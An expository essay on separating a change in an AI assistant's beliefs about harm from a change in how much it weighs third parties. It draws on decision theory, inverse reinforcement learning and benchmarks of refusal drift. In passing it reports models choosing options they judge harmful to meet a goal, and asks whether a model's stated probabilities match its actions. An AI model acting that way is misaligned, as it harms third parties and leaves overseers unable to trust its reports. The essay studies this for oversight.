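# Telling changed beliefs from changed value weights when an AI system's trade-offs shift

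## Two explanations for the same change in behavior

Many assistants built on large language models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Some tasks put a third party at risk, meaning someone the action affects who is neither the assistant's user nor its operator (the business that deploys it). The assistant then has to weigh the user's wishes against that person's safety, and the point at which it stops doing what the user asked can move. It may move because the model now assigns the harm a higher probability, or because it now gives the same expected harm more weight.

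Suppose a tenant with bedbugs asks an AI assistant to help fumigate a flat this afternoon without telling the neighbors. The earlier version of the assistant, before some change to the model, draws up the plan. The later version, after the change, won't continue until the neighbors have been warned. The change may have come from training, from the model's memory of past conversations, or from the text in its context.

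Shifts of this general kind are easy to find. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases on the same tests and found fewer refusals from the newer GPT and Claude models but more from the newer Qwen model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The newest version scored 65% lower than the earlier ones on a measure of how well refusals separate the riskier prompts from the harmless ones, and it was no better at refusing the riskiest. These figures show that something changed, but as Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) point out in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, a rate measures how often a behavior occurs and doesn't explain why.

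### The trade-off rule

Four quantities are enough to describe the tenant's case. The model's belief, p, is the probability it assigns to an outcome, here that gas gets through the wall and makes a neighbor ill. The severity, H, is how large that harm would be if it occurred, regardless of its probability. The benefit, B, is what the user gains from having the job done today and in silence. The value weight, k, is how much a unit of third-party safety counts in the model's choices relative to a unit of the user's wishes. At k = 1, the two count equally.

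Helping as asked brings the user B and exposes the neighbors to an expected harm of p × H, which the weight turns into p × k × H. Insisting on a warning, in this simplified case, removes the whole risk and costs the user the whole of B. So the model protects the neighbors when

p × k × H > B

and otherwise helps. Let B = 1, which fixes the unit, and H = 20, so that a poisoned neighbor is twenty times as bad as a lost afternoon. The earlier version has p = 0.03 and k = 1. The left side comes to 0.6, less than 1, and it helps.

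Suppose the later version has learned that flats in such buildings often share ventilation ducts, and puts p at 0.08. The left side becomes 1.6 and the model protects. Suppose instead that p is still 0.03, but further training has raised k to about 2.67. The left side is again 1.6, so the tenant meets the same demand and the model exceeds the threshold by the same margin. A combination of the two changes can also give 1.6 (p = 0.05 with k = 1.6, for instance), and the same ambiguity arises with other numbers. Raising H to about 53 would also give 1.6, though people disagree over whether a changed view of severity is a change of belief or of values.

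Dividing both sides of the rule by k × H gives p > B/(kH). The right-hand side is the switching probability. When the probability of harm is above it, the model protects the third party instead of doing what the user asked. For the earlier version, the switching probability is 1/20, or 0.05. If the belief changed, p rose from 0.03 to 0.08, above the threshold, which stayed at 0.05. If the weight changed, the threshold fell to about 0.019, below p, which stayed at 0.03.

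In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use the same arithmetic in terms of errors. If missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(r + 1). In the tenant's case, a needless warning does 1 unit of harm. A missed poisoning does 20, minus the 1 that the user gained from it, so r = 19 and the threshold is again 0.05.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also lists the probability of a harm and its severity as separate considerations to set against the benefits of an action. Anthropic counts both among the factors that affect how much "weight" a potential harm deserves, whereas the value weight k excludes both. The document also implies some very low switching probabilities. Anthropic thinks certain tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline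 them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Under the rule, that puts k × H at more than a thousand, or a million, times B.

### Why the cause matters

If the later version is wrong about the ducts, the developer can correct the source it relied on or show it the building's ventilation plan. If the later version is right, the earlier one needed correcting. If the value weight changed instead, the developer has to revisit the training or instructions that changed it.

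Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found both causes behind one kind of protective choice. In their scenes, a person or animal is at little risk while an object faces worse damage, and the model has to choose which to deal with first. In one scene, a dog stands in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in. For eight such scenes, Li and colleagues asked about each risk separately before asking for the choice. Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured decisions instead of prose, rated the object low-risk in 39 of 64 conversations and put the living subject first in all 39. When it rated the object high-risk, it chose the object 23 times out of 25. Most of its protective choices therefore came with a mistaken belief about the object's risk. Qwen3.5-27B, allowed to reason before answering, ranked the risks correctly in every conversation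 and still put the living subject first in 58% of them.

Changed beliefs and changed value weights should respond to different corrections, and the same experiments partly support this. When Li and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning of four models giving people or animals priority over property, subject-first choices rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Inserting a reminder of the physical facts instead moved choices toward the object by 0.7 to 5.2 points. In the example they print, the model had already noted both risks correctly, so the reminder had little to correct. They did not test the reminder on Jev, where it should have a larger effect if this reasoning is right.

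But a correction aimed only at a model's beliefs can also change the value weights implied by its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the true probability of illness in diagnosis tasks. The models then acted as if deferring a decision had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

The two explanations also predict different responses to other requests. A new belief about gas and ducts should affect responses to requests that involve them, while a new weight should affect responses to any request that endangers a third party, but not to one that endangers only the user. The table keeps B = 1 and H = 20 and assumes that the only belief to change was the one about gas.

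| Request | Belief changed (gas risk 0.08, k = 1) | Weight changed (gas risk 0.03, k ≈ 2.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Fumigate the flat without warning the neighbors | 1.6: protects | 1.6: protects |
| Burn weeds along a neighbor's fence (fire risk 0.03) | 0.6: helps | 1.6: protects |
| Fumigate a cabin where only the tenant sleeps next door to the gas | 1.6: insists on precautions | 0.6: helps |

Only the weight explanation involves a change of values. A model that applies its old weights to new facts has kept its values, so a developer who treats every new protective choice as a drift in values will raise false alarms. A developer can also miss a large change in values because the model's behavior in a given case stays the same. If k rises to 2.67 while p happens to fall to about 0.011, the left side of the rule is still 0.6 and the model keeps helping the tenant.

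Models can judge an option more harmful and still choose it. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had models act as managers who could meet a target by harming people or accept a worse result. They also asked the models which option was more harmful, on a seven-point scale where 1 meant that the goal-serving option was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. Qwen-3-8B gave the lowest average rating, 1.07, but avoided the harmful option only 7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the highest, 2.99, and avoided it 96% of the time. Simhi and colleagues attribute the harmful choices to flawed prioritization. Their scale does not isolate p, since a model can judge one option worse because harm is more likely or because it is more severe. But harm judgments alone would have predicted that Qwen-3-8B would avoid the harmful option more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

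### Why a version has rates and not answers

So far the tenant's assistant has either helped or protected, but real assistants do both. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so the same version of the assistant may help a tenant on Monday and demand a warning on Tuesday, even if the tenant uses the same words.

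Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) on different runs. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, partly because arithmetic on graphics chips does not repeat exactly and partly because the grading model made mistakes. Larger models vary widely in how consistent they are. Li and colleagues took four samples per prompt and found that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided contradicting itself on 92% of prompts and MiniMax M3 on 25%.

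A version is therefore better described by its choice rate, the share of answers in which it protects. Yamin and colleagues get from a rule to a rate by adding random noise to the expected losses. For the tenant, their model gives

probability of protecting = 1 / (1 + exp((B − p × k × H) / s))

where s is the size of the noise. With s = 0.2, the earlier version protects in about 12% of answers and the later one in about 95%, whichever of p and k has moved. The switching probability becomes the value of p at which a version protects half the time. Someone who took a single answer from each version would still see no difference about 16% of the time, and smaller shifts are much easier to miss. Noise can also pass for a shift. If s rises from 0.2 to 1 while p and k stay where they were, the earlier version's rate goes from 12% to 40%. Comparisons between versions need many samples, drawn at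 the same settings.

Jaipersaud and Creager describe two ways of measuring the rate. When the prompt forces a choice between A and B, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can get the rate from them without sampling. When the model replies freely, the researcher has to sample many replies and classify them. Some will fit neither option; for example, the assistant might suggest a pest-control firm. Anthropic similarly writes that because so many people send Claude similar messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices", and it recommends imagining 1,000 users sending the same message.

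### A description of behavior

The rule describes which choices go with which circumstances. A network can fit the rule without representing p, k and H internally or multiplying them. Yamin and colleagues state that their method covers observable behavior and not the mechanisms that produce it. Smolin and Wilder likewise treat belief as a quantity whose use is justified if it predicts what a model will do.

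How well such a description fits depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder tested decisions on kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of survey experiments. The stronger models came close to acting on a threshold in a single inferred belief, while the weaker ones followed it only loosely. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Jaipersaud and Creager found that two scores, one for the importance of a goal and one for the severity of the harm needed to keep it, combined additively and explained over half of the variation in choices held out for testing. That is good evidence of a trade-off, though much of the variation remains unexplained. In *ManagerBench*, every model grew more careful as the share of people harmed went up, as the rule predicts. But a larger benefit, which should have made them less careful, had little effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Either B carries little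 weight in their choices, or they were already so far past the threshold that the increase was too small to move them back across it.

A change in behavior may also start outside the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and they attribute the high refusal rate more to the route requests take to the models than to the models' learned parameters. If a filter had stopped the tenant's request before it reached the assistant, p and k would describe the filter and the model together, because they are fitted to the answers the tenant received.

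## Why choices alone cannot decide

In the rule p × k × H > B, the belief p and the value weight k appear only as a product. Someone who watches the later version of the assistant handle a thousand fumigation requests that vary in severity and in benefit to the user can work out that p × k is 0.08. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of them would fix its value. These requests identify the product but not p or k separately.

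The same difficulty arises for any agent that maximizes expected utility, not only for one with a rule this simple. Decision theorists have argued about it for more than half a century.

### The rescaling argument

In expected utility theory, an agent doesn't know which of several states of the world is the actual one, and it assigns each state s a probability p(s). Each action a has a utility u(a, s) in each state, a number for how good the result would be there. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

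sum over all s of p(s) × u(a, s)

We can model the tenant's case with two states. In the bad state the gas would make an unwarned neighbor ill, and in the good state it would not. Insisting on a warning has a utility of 0 in both. Helping adds a utility of 1 for the user in both states and subtracts 20 for the harm to the neighbor in the bad one. If we lower the probability of the bad state from 0.08 to 0.03, we can compensate by multiplying each state's utilities by that state's old probability divided by its new one.

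| | Belief of 0.08 | Belief of 0.03, utilities rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of helping in the bad state | 1 − 20 = −19 | −19 × 0.08/0.03 = −50.67 |
| Utility of helping in the good state | 1 | 1 × 0.92/0.97 = 0.948 |
| Expected utility of helping | 0.08 × (−19) + 0.92 × 1 = −0.6 | 0.03 × (−50.67) + 0.97 × 0.948 = −0.6 |
| Expected utility of insisting on a warning | 0 | 0 |

The trick works for any number of states and actions. Take any other probabilities q that are positive in the same states as p. Then

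sum of p(s) × u(a, s) = sum of q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(a, s)

because each q(s) cancels. The bracket and the old utility together make a new utility. Every action keeps exactly the expected utility it had, so no choice between any two actions can favor p over q. Choice rates don't help either, as long as they depend only on expected utilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that choices fix probability and utility only as a pair. Among all the probabilities that rule out no state, the agent's own is "fully unidentified".

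The rescaled account in the table differs a little from a plain rise in k, because it multiplies everything that happens in the bad state by 2.67, including the user's free afternoon, whereas a higher k multiplies only the neighbor's illness. Fumigation requests never reveal this difference, because helping gives the user the same benefit in both states. Only a bet on the gas, meaning a choice whose benefit to the user depends on whether the gas gets through, could reveal it.

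The assistant's response to a tenant who wants to burn weeds along a fence can tell the two explanations apart only if no belief other than the one about gas can have changed. Otherwise, an assistant that now demands a warning before the burning may have come to think fire more likely as well, and one that helps fumigate a cabin where only the tenant sleeps may think the cabin better sealed than the flat. Each new kind of event involves another belief that may have changed, so a model that has come to expect more harm to third parties from every kind of event can make the same choices as a model that has come to care more about them. It is reasonable to prefer the changed-values explanation because it needs one change where the changed-beliefs explanation needs dozens, but that preference rests on simplicity, since the choices fit both.

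### How decision theory gets a unique probability

Several famous theorems appear to contradict this, since they derive a single probability from an agent's choices. In work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey started from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If the agent is indifferent between winning x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with the prizes swapped, Ramsey gives the event a probability of one half. He then uses it to measure utilities and, from those, other probabilities.

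Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 needs no special event. Savage treats an act as an assignment of a consequence to every state, and lays down postulates for preferences among acts. Two of them concern the role of the state:

- If the agent prefers one consequence to another outright, it also prefers it given any event that matters to its choices.
- If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prizes.

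Savage uses these and the other postulates to derive one probability for each event and a utility that depends only on the consequence. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the construction in 1963 by making the consequences lotteries with known odds, which the agent plays once the state is known. The known odds make it possible to measure how the agent's utility rises from prize to prize within each state. If the utilities have the same shape in every state, the theorem treats any difference in their scale as a difference in probability.

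The rescaling argument blocks that attribution. All these results depend on the assumption that a given consequence is worth the same in every state. When it isn't, utility is state-dependent. Savage's postulates rule out some forms of state-dependence, such as a reversed ranking of the prizes, but they allow an agent who values every prize half as much in one state as in another. Ramsey's event has the same weakness. An agent is also indifferent to swapping the prizes if it gives the event a probability of 1/3 and values prizes twice as much when the event happens.

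Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the "unique" probability depends on what the analyst counts as a constant outcome. Their example, which Baccelli restates, uses two currencies, here dollars and euros. The agent values money in proportion to its amount. A euro is worth one dollar in state A and two dollars in state B. An analyst who offers bets in dollars finds that the agent values a dollar on A and a dollar on B equally, and infers probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. An analyst who offers bets in euros finds that the agent values a euro on B twice as highly as a euro on A, and infers 1/3 and 2/3. Both have followed the method correctly, and no further bet can show which currency is the constant one.

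The natural unit for measuring the assistant's trade-offs is benefit to the user. An analyst who assumes that a favor to the user counts the same whether or not a neighbor is in danger will infer from the assistant's choices that it puts the probability of danger at 0.08. If the favor actually counts about 2.8 times as much when the neighbor is in danger, the same choices imply a probability of 0.03.

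### Bets on an event the agent cares about

When someone bets on a coin toss, it is fair to assume that the currency of the bet is worth the same to them whether the coin lands heads or tails. That assumption becomes doubtful when the agent has a stake in the event. Aumann gave the standard example in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it at length. Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find out by letting him bet on the result.

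Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely to survive as to die, but would enjoy any sum of money half as much if she died. A dollar paid if she survives is then worth 0.5 × 1 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5. He prefers to bet on her survival, and Savage's method puts her chance of survival at 2/3. Or suppose her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him. Then he won't bet any money on her death, and the method assigns a probability of zero to an event he thinks has a 50% chance. Neither reaction violates any of Savage's postulates, so his bets give no sign that these probabilities are wrong.

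Other reactions do show up in his choices. If widowhood would make him more cautious with money, the event he prefers to bet on changes with the size of the prizes. If it would make him an ascetic who prefers less money to more, his ranking of sums reverses between the two states. Either pattern of choices violates a postulate, so the decision theorist at least learns that the method has failed.

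The error can also go in the opposite direction. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of someone buying health insurance. The purchase is equally consistent with a high probability of injury and with a low probability combined with a large subjective loss. If the buyer would need money more after an injury, an analyst who assumes constant utility will find them too pessimistic, whereas Mr. Smith looked too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on whether the stakes are worth more or less in the bad state.

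An assistant that gives weight to third parties is in Mr. Smith's position. Suppose the tenant has fumigated without telling the neighbors, and the assistant has time to help with only one of two letters. One replies to a claim for damages and is useful only if a neighbor has fallen ill. The other asks the landlord to return the deposit and is useful only if no neighbor has. A researcher could vary how much each letter is worth to the tenant, find the point at which the assistant switches between them, and infer the odds it assigns to a neighbor having fallen ill.

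Suppose the assistant believes there is a 0.08 probability that a neighbor is ill, but gives the tenant's convenience half its usual value if one is. Its choices then match those of an assistant that values convenience the same in either case and puts the probability of illness at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.92), or about 0.042. If further training leads it to ignore the tenant's convenience altogether when a neighbor is ill, the probability inferred from its choices drops to zero. Its belief has stayed at 0.08 and only the value it gives the tenant's convenience has changed, but the developer would conclude that it had grown steadily more confident that the neighbors are safe.

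### Replies from decision theory

Savage replied to Aumann that sums of money are the wrong consequences. For Mr. Smith, whose wife may die, "fifty dollars and she has survived" and "fifty dollars and she has died" are different consequences. Once the description of a consequence includes the state, its utility no longer has to vary with the state. Baccelli objects that Savage's method must be able to attach any consequence to any state. Someone using it would have to ask Mr. Smith about an act that brings him fifty dollars and a living wife in the state in which she has died.

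The trade-off rule already follows Savage's advice, since it counts the neighbor's illness as part of the result of helping, and it meets the same obstacle. To separate p from k by Savage's method, a researcher would have to offer the assistant an impossible option, in which the gas poisons a neighbor although no gas got through the wall. The fuller description makes utility constant by ruling out the choices that could have measured the belief.

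Many economists would reply that the product of probability and utility is all anyone needs. Baccelli describes a school of decision theorists who predict behavior from a single value for each outcome in each state, which combines probability and utility without trying to separate them. A developer who only wants to know how the assistant will treat the next fumigation request can do the same.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, go further by choosing a single set of probabilities by convention. They scale the agent's utilities so that a small gain on top of present wealth is worth the same in every state, and attribute any remaining difference in how the agent weighs the states to the probabilities. These probabilities are good enough for finance. Kenneth Arrow had shown that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly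 when its expected return is higher than a safe asset's, and with these probabilities the theorem holds even for investors whose utility depends on the state.

The choice of convention also survives new information. If two accounts with different probabilities fit an agent's choices, and each updates on the same evidence by Bayes' rule, they go on predicting the same choices. Suppose an inspector gives the tenant's wall a clean report, and such a report is four times as likely for a sound wall as for a leaky one. A belief of 0.08 falls to 0.021 and a belief of 0.03 falls to 0.008. With the utilities from the table, the assistant now helps on either account. So a developer can't find the right account just by giving the assistant evidence and watching what it does. (A scenario that states the probability outright is a different matter, if the assistant accepts the figure, because it replaces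 the belief instead of updating it.)

Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that their probabilities need not match the agent's beliefs and change when the agent's wealth does. In one of their examples, a person is equally likely to live or die, and their utility equals their wealth if they live and the square root of their wealth if they die. The convention puts the probability of death at 9% if the person's wealth is 25 and at 5% if it is 100. Anyone tracking that probability as the person grew richer would wrongly conclude that the person had come to think death less likely.

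A convention therefore misleads when it is used to explain a change, because it settles the answer in advance. If k is fixed at 1 for every version of the assistant, all new caution counts as a change of belief by definition, whereas if p is fixed, it all counts as a change of weight. Both conventions predict the response to the next fumigation request equally well, but the first implies that the developer should correct a fact, and the second that the developer should revisit the training.

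Choice rates could in principle separate the two accounts. According to Mononen, Lu (2019) identifies how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another in different states by comparing its random choices before and after it updates its beliefs. In the tenant example, the expected utility of helping after the inspector's report is 0.574 on one account and 0.552 on the other, because updating changes the scale of the two slightly differently. With noise of s = 0.2, as in the earlier example, the assistant would help in 94.6% of answers on the first account and 94.1% on the second. A researcher would need a great many answers to detect that half a percentage point. The assistant would also have to follow Bayes' rule exactly and its noise would have to stay the same, because small departures from either would hide the difference.

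**Ranges of probability.** Mononen addresses the problem by dropping expected utility. Some agents may have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one, and under one well-known rule they judge each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. Suppose the assistant's range for the gas runs from 0.08 to 0.10. The rescaling in the table multiplied the probability of the bad state by 0.375 and that of the good state by 1.054, which turned 0.08 and 0.92 into 0.03 and 0.97. The same factors turn 0.10 and 0.90 into 0.0375 and 0.949, which are no longer probabilities because they add up to 0.986. With two states, no factors other than 1 make the probabilities add up to 1 at both ends of the range, so the rescaling argument fails.

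Mononen proves this for any number of states and for a large family of decision rules, as long as the agent's uncertainty is "full-dimensional", which means roughly that the agent is unsure of the relative odds of any two states. In the insurance case, a buyer who considers every probability of injury from 0 to 1 and always assumes the worst buys enough cover to be equally well off injured or healthy. The amount they buy therefore reveals which outcomes in the two states have equal utility, which cannot be inferred from the choices of an expected-utility maximizer.

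Baccelli also argued in 2019 that some models of this kind can identify beliefs. Mononen disputes the proof, arguing that the probabilities it assigns to each act are themselves not unique. Both agree that the problem remains unsolved for expected utility.

How much this helps depends on how language models decide. Smolin and Wilder found a single threshold in the stronger models' decisions. That is what an expected-utility maximizer would show, and it gives no sign of the probability ranges that Mononen's method needs. Even where a model does weigh a range, Baccelli points out that a set of probabilities recovered from choices seems to mix what the agent believes with its attitude to uncertainty. If the later version's range is higher than the earlier one's, the assistant may have learned something about ventilation ducts, or it may have become more cautious about what it doesn't know, and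 its choices may not show which.

Another proposal relies on agents that can influence the event in question. Jacques Drèze developed it from 1961 on, and for a long time many theorists thought it was the only way to recover beliefs from choices. Baccelli shows that it can work if, among other things, exerting the influence is no burden to the agent, or always the same burden. An assistant can influence the event by telling the tenant to seal the wall first. But sealing a wall takes up the tenant's afternoon, and how much weight the assistant gives that afternoon is part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

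In 2015 Baccelli concluded that where the agent has no influence on the event, no complete solution can rely on choices alone. (The 2019 paper relaxes this for some models outside expected utility.) As an example of what other data to collect, Baccelli uses a method due to Karni and Schmeidler. The decision theorist first records Mr. Smith's bets. Mr. Smith then ranks imagined situations, such as having a hundred dollars and a wife who has survived, or nothing and a wife who has died. He also ranks lotteries over such situations. Because the odds in these lotteries are given, his own opinion of the operation does not affect how he ranks them.

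Suppose the rankings show that money would be worth half as much to Mr. Smith if his wife died. His bets favored the operation's success by two to one. Dividing those odds by the difference in utility gives even odds, which is what he believes. But he could never face some of these comparisons as real choices, because they compare a world where the operation has certainly succeeded with one where it has certainly failed. So Baccelli thinks economists have to give up the rule that only choices count as evidence.

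Of these replies, this one comes closest to what a developer needs, because it yields a belief and a utility separately for each version of a model. It is also easier to apply to a language model than to a person. Researchers can write scenarios with stated probabilities, or look for a proxy that changes with the belief but not with the value weight. The method assumes that the preferences an agent expresses about imagined situations also drive its real choices. A comparison over time requires this to hold for both versions. Training that changed how a model answers hypothetical questions but not how it acts in real tasks would produce a spurious change in the inferred belief.

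### The same limit in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met the problem when they tried to infer goals from behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent and looks for a reward function, a score for each situation or action, that would make the agent's behavior optimal. Researchers usually assume that the agent knows how its environment works, which fixes its beliefs in advance. Even so, the reward is only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow down the candidates without singling one out. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because all actions are then equally good. The agent's decisions also stay the same if every reward is doubled, or if it gets a bonus for entering a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it.

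If the agent's beliefs are unknown as well as its values, more explanations fit the same choice. A delivery robot that takes the long way around a playground may give great weight to the children's safety, or its map may show the gate as locked.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) take the agent's utility as known and ask what its behavior reveals about its beliefs. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the results of every decision and records the utility each time.

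Even this much data leaves gaps. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models agree on every frequency the observer could record. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that a second drug holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment now has a success rate of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Under the other, the rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The record doesn't show which model the AI uses, so nobody can tell which treatment it will pick. This also limits the reply that the product of belief and weight is enough for prediction, because accounts that agree on all past choices can predict different choices when the circumstances change.

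Bellot and colleagues write in their introduction that behavior alone provably can't reveal how fair or how harmful an AI takes its own decisions to be. They prove this for fairness, because any behavior is compatible both with an AI that sees its decision as perfectly fair and with one that sees it as very unfair. For harm, the theorem gives a range, which can be narrow, so their claim about harm is stronger than what they prove.

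They define the harm of a decision as the probability that a person would have been well under some default decision and is not well under the one taken. No observer sees both outcomes for the same person, so the frequencies only set limits on the harm. Suppose 97% of neighbors stay well if the tenant warns them and 92% if he doesn't. If the 3% who fall ill despite a warning would also have fallen ill without one, silence harms 5%. If they would all have stayed well without one, silence harms 8%. A grounded assistant must put the harm of silence somewhere between these limits. (The formula printed in the theorem would give 89% to 92%, because it uses the probability of staying well where the proof calls for the probability of falling ill.) If a warning removed the whole risk, as in the simplified case, both limits would be 8%.

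So an observer can learn a good deal about perceived harm from behavior, but only because of the assumptions. Grounding sets the assistant's belief equal to the true frequency, and the observer reads the assistant's utility from the record. When a trade-off shifts, a developer knows neither the belief nor the utility, so they can't use a theorem that assumes a correct belief to determine whether the belief has changed.

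Bellot and colleagues also work out what follows from weaker assumptions. They subtract the first treatment's expected utility, as the AI sees it, from the second's, which gives a number from −1 to 1. For the grounded medical AI under the second drug, the data imply that this difference is at least −0.4. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, this lower bound falls to −0.55.

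In the next case, the AI may pursue a utility of its own instead of the recorded one. If the AI's utility also counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, the guarantee is −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two utilities are related, the guarantee falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the record of behavior no longer constrains the gap.

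## Measuring what the model believes about the harm

The assistant's choices about fumigation reveal only the product of its belief and its value weight. To separate the two, a developer needs evidence about the belief that doesn't come from those choices. The easiest way to get it is to ask the model for a probability. The model's answer may differ from the probability that guides its choices, so the developer has to ask carefully and then check the answers against behavior.

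### How to ask

The question has to define the harm precisely. "How likely is this to hurt someone?" leaves the assistant to decide what counts as hurt. A later version that has begun to count headaches will report a higher probability even if its beliefs about the gas haven't changed. A better question names the action, the people, the outcome and the period: if the tenant fumigates this afternoon and tells nobody, what is the probability that at least one neighbor needs medical treatment for gas exposure within 48 hours? This wording also holds severity roughly constant, so a changed view of H is less likely to be mistaken for a change in p. Without the "if" clause, a version may report a low risk because it expects to persuade the tenant to warn the neighbors and expects the warning to work.

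The question about risk belongs in a separate conversation from the request for help. Yamin, Tang and colleagues note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026; not the source of the noise formula) that asking people for their beliefs can affect what they do next. With language models, they avoid this by eliciting the belief and the action in separate contexts. The action could also affect the reported belief, since an assistant that has just refused the tenant may report a high risk because that fits the refusal. But if the change under study came from memory or from text in the context, the new conversation has to include that material. Otherwise the "before" and "after" answers will both come from the unchanged assistant.

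One answer from each version is not enough. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same probability question to the same model, the answers had a standard deviation of nearly 0.10 on average. In the tenant example, the two versions' answers, 0.03 and 0.08, differ by only half that. With this much noise, a developer would need about 30 answers from each version for the gap to reach twice its standard error, though answers may well vary less when the probabilities are small.

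Repeating a single wording can also hide a large error. On questions about diabetes, Llama-4 Scout's repeated answers had a standard deviation of only 0.04, but they typically moved by 0.25 when Yamin and colleagues added a few sentences explaining how they would score the estimate. With only the original wording, the model's estimates would have looked stable. The developer therefore needs to test both versions with the same set of several wordings. If the later version reports a higher risk under all of them, its reports have probably changed, but if it does so under only one, it may just be interpreting that wording differently.

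### Why rewards for honesty don't carry over

Economists who want honest probabilities from people often pay for them with a scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports r loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If they believe the probability is p, their expected loss is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

which is smallest when r = p. Someone who believes 0.08 expects to lose 0.0736 by reporting 0.08, 0.0761 by reporting 0.03 and 0.0880 by reporting 0.20. Honesty is the best policy, provided that the person wants to lose as little as possible.

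That assumption is safe for people and money, but Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify any particular utility function for a language model, or to offer one a credible incentive in a simulation. Announcing a penalty for squared error only adds text to the prompt. In three of the four models they tested, the announcement changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. It changed Llama-4 Scout's answers a great deal, but that doesn't make the new answers more honest.

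A scoring rule that rewards a dishonest answer would better test whether a model responds to announced penalties. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best report for any belief below one half is 0, so a model that responded to the penalty would answer 0 to every question about a harm it considers unlikely. Yamin and colleagues include this rule in one of their prompts.

Even a credible reward would have the same problem as the surgeon's bet on his wife's operation, because a score that depends on whether a neighbor falls ill is a bet on the neighbor's illness. Suppose the assistant believes the probability of illness is 0.08 but cares half as much about its score if a neighbor is ill. It then minimizes its expected loss by reporting about 0.042, the same wrong figure inferred from its choices between the two letters.

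### Checking the reports against choices

Without a way to reward honesty, a developer can still check whether a model's reports fit what it does. Yamin and colleagues work out what this requires when nobody knows the model's utilities. They consider a broad class of nearly rational agents, which choose each action a with a probability q(a). The agent sets these probabilities to maximize

sum over all a of q(a) × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

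where C is a cost that can keep the choices from being all-or-nothing. One form of C gives the noise formula used for the tenant's assistant. Another penalizes departures from a default policy, as many methods for training language models do. In every case, the details of a request affect the choice only through the agent's belief. Two testable conditions follow.

One is sufficiency. Once the reported belief is known, the action should carry no further information about the outcome. In symbols,

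a ⊥ θ | p

where θ is the true state, p is the reported probability and ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose a developer collects all the flats for which the assistant reported a risk of 0.05, and later finds out which walls leaked. If 9% leaked where the assistant had insisted on a warning and 2% where it had simply helped, its choices contained information about the walls that its reports left out.

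The other condition is monotonicity. As the reported probability of harm rises, choices should shift toward the actions that are worth relatively more if the harm is real. With two options, this means that the share of protective answers must never fall as p rises. With more options, let d(a) be the utility of action a in the bad state minus its utility in the good one. The average of d over the model's choices must not fall:

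sum of q(a) × d(a) at p ≤ sum of q(a) × d(a) at p′, whenever p < p′

The researcher doesn't know the values of d, so a program searches for any set of values that makes the inequality hold. The model fails only if no such set exists.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four diagnosis tasks. The cases for heart disease and diabetes came from patient records, and those for fever and for crying in infants came from probability models built by a pediatric expert. They drew 200 cases for each task and questioned each tested model five times about every case. In one context, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would choose if it had to. Those two answers together correspond to one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

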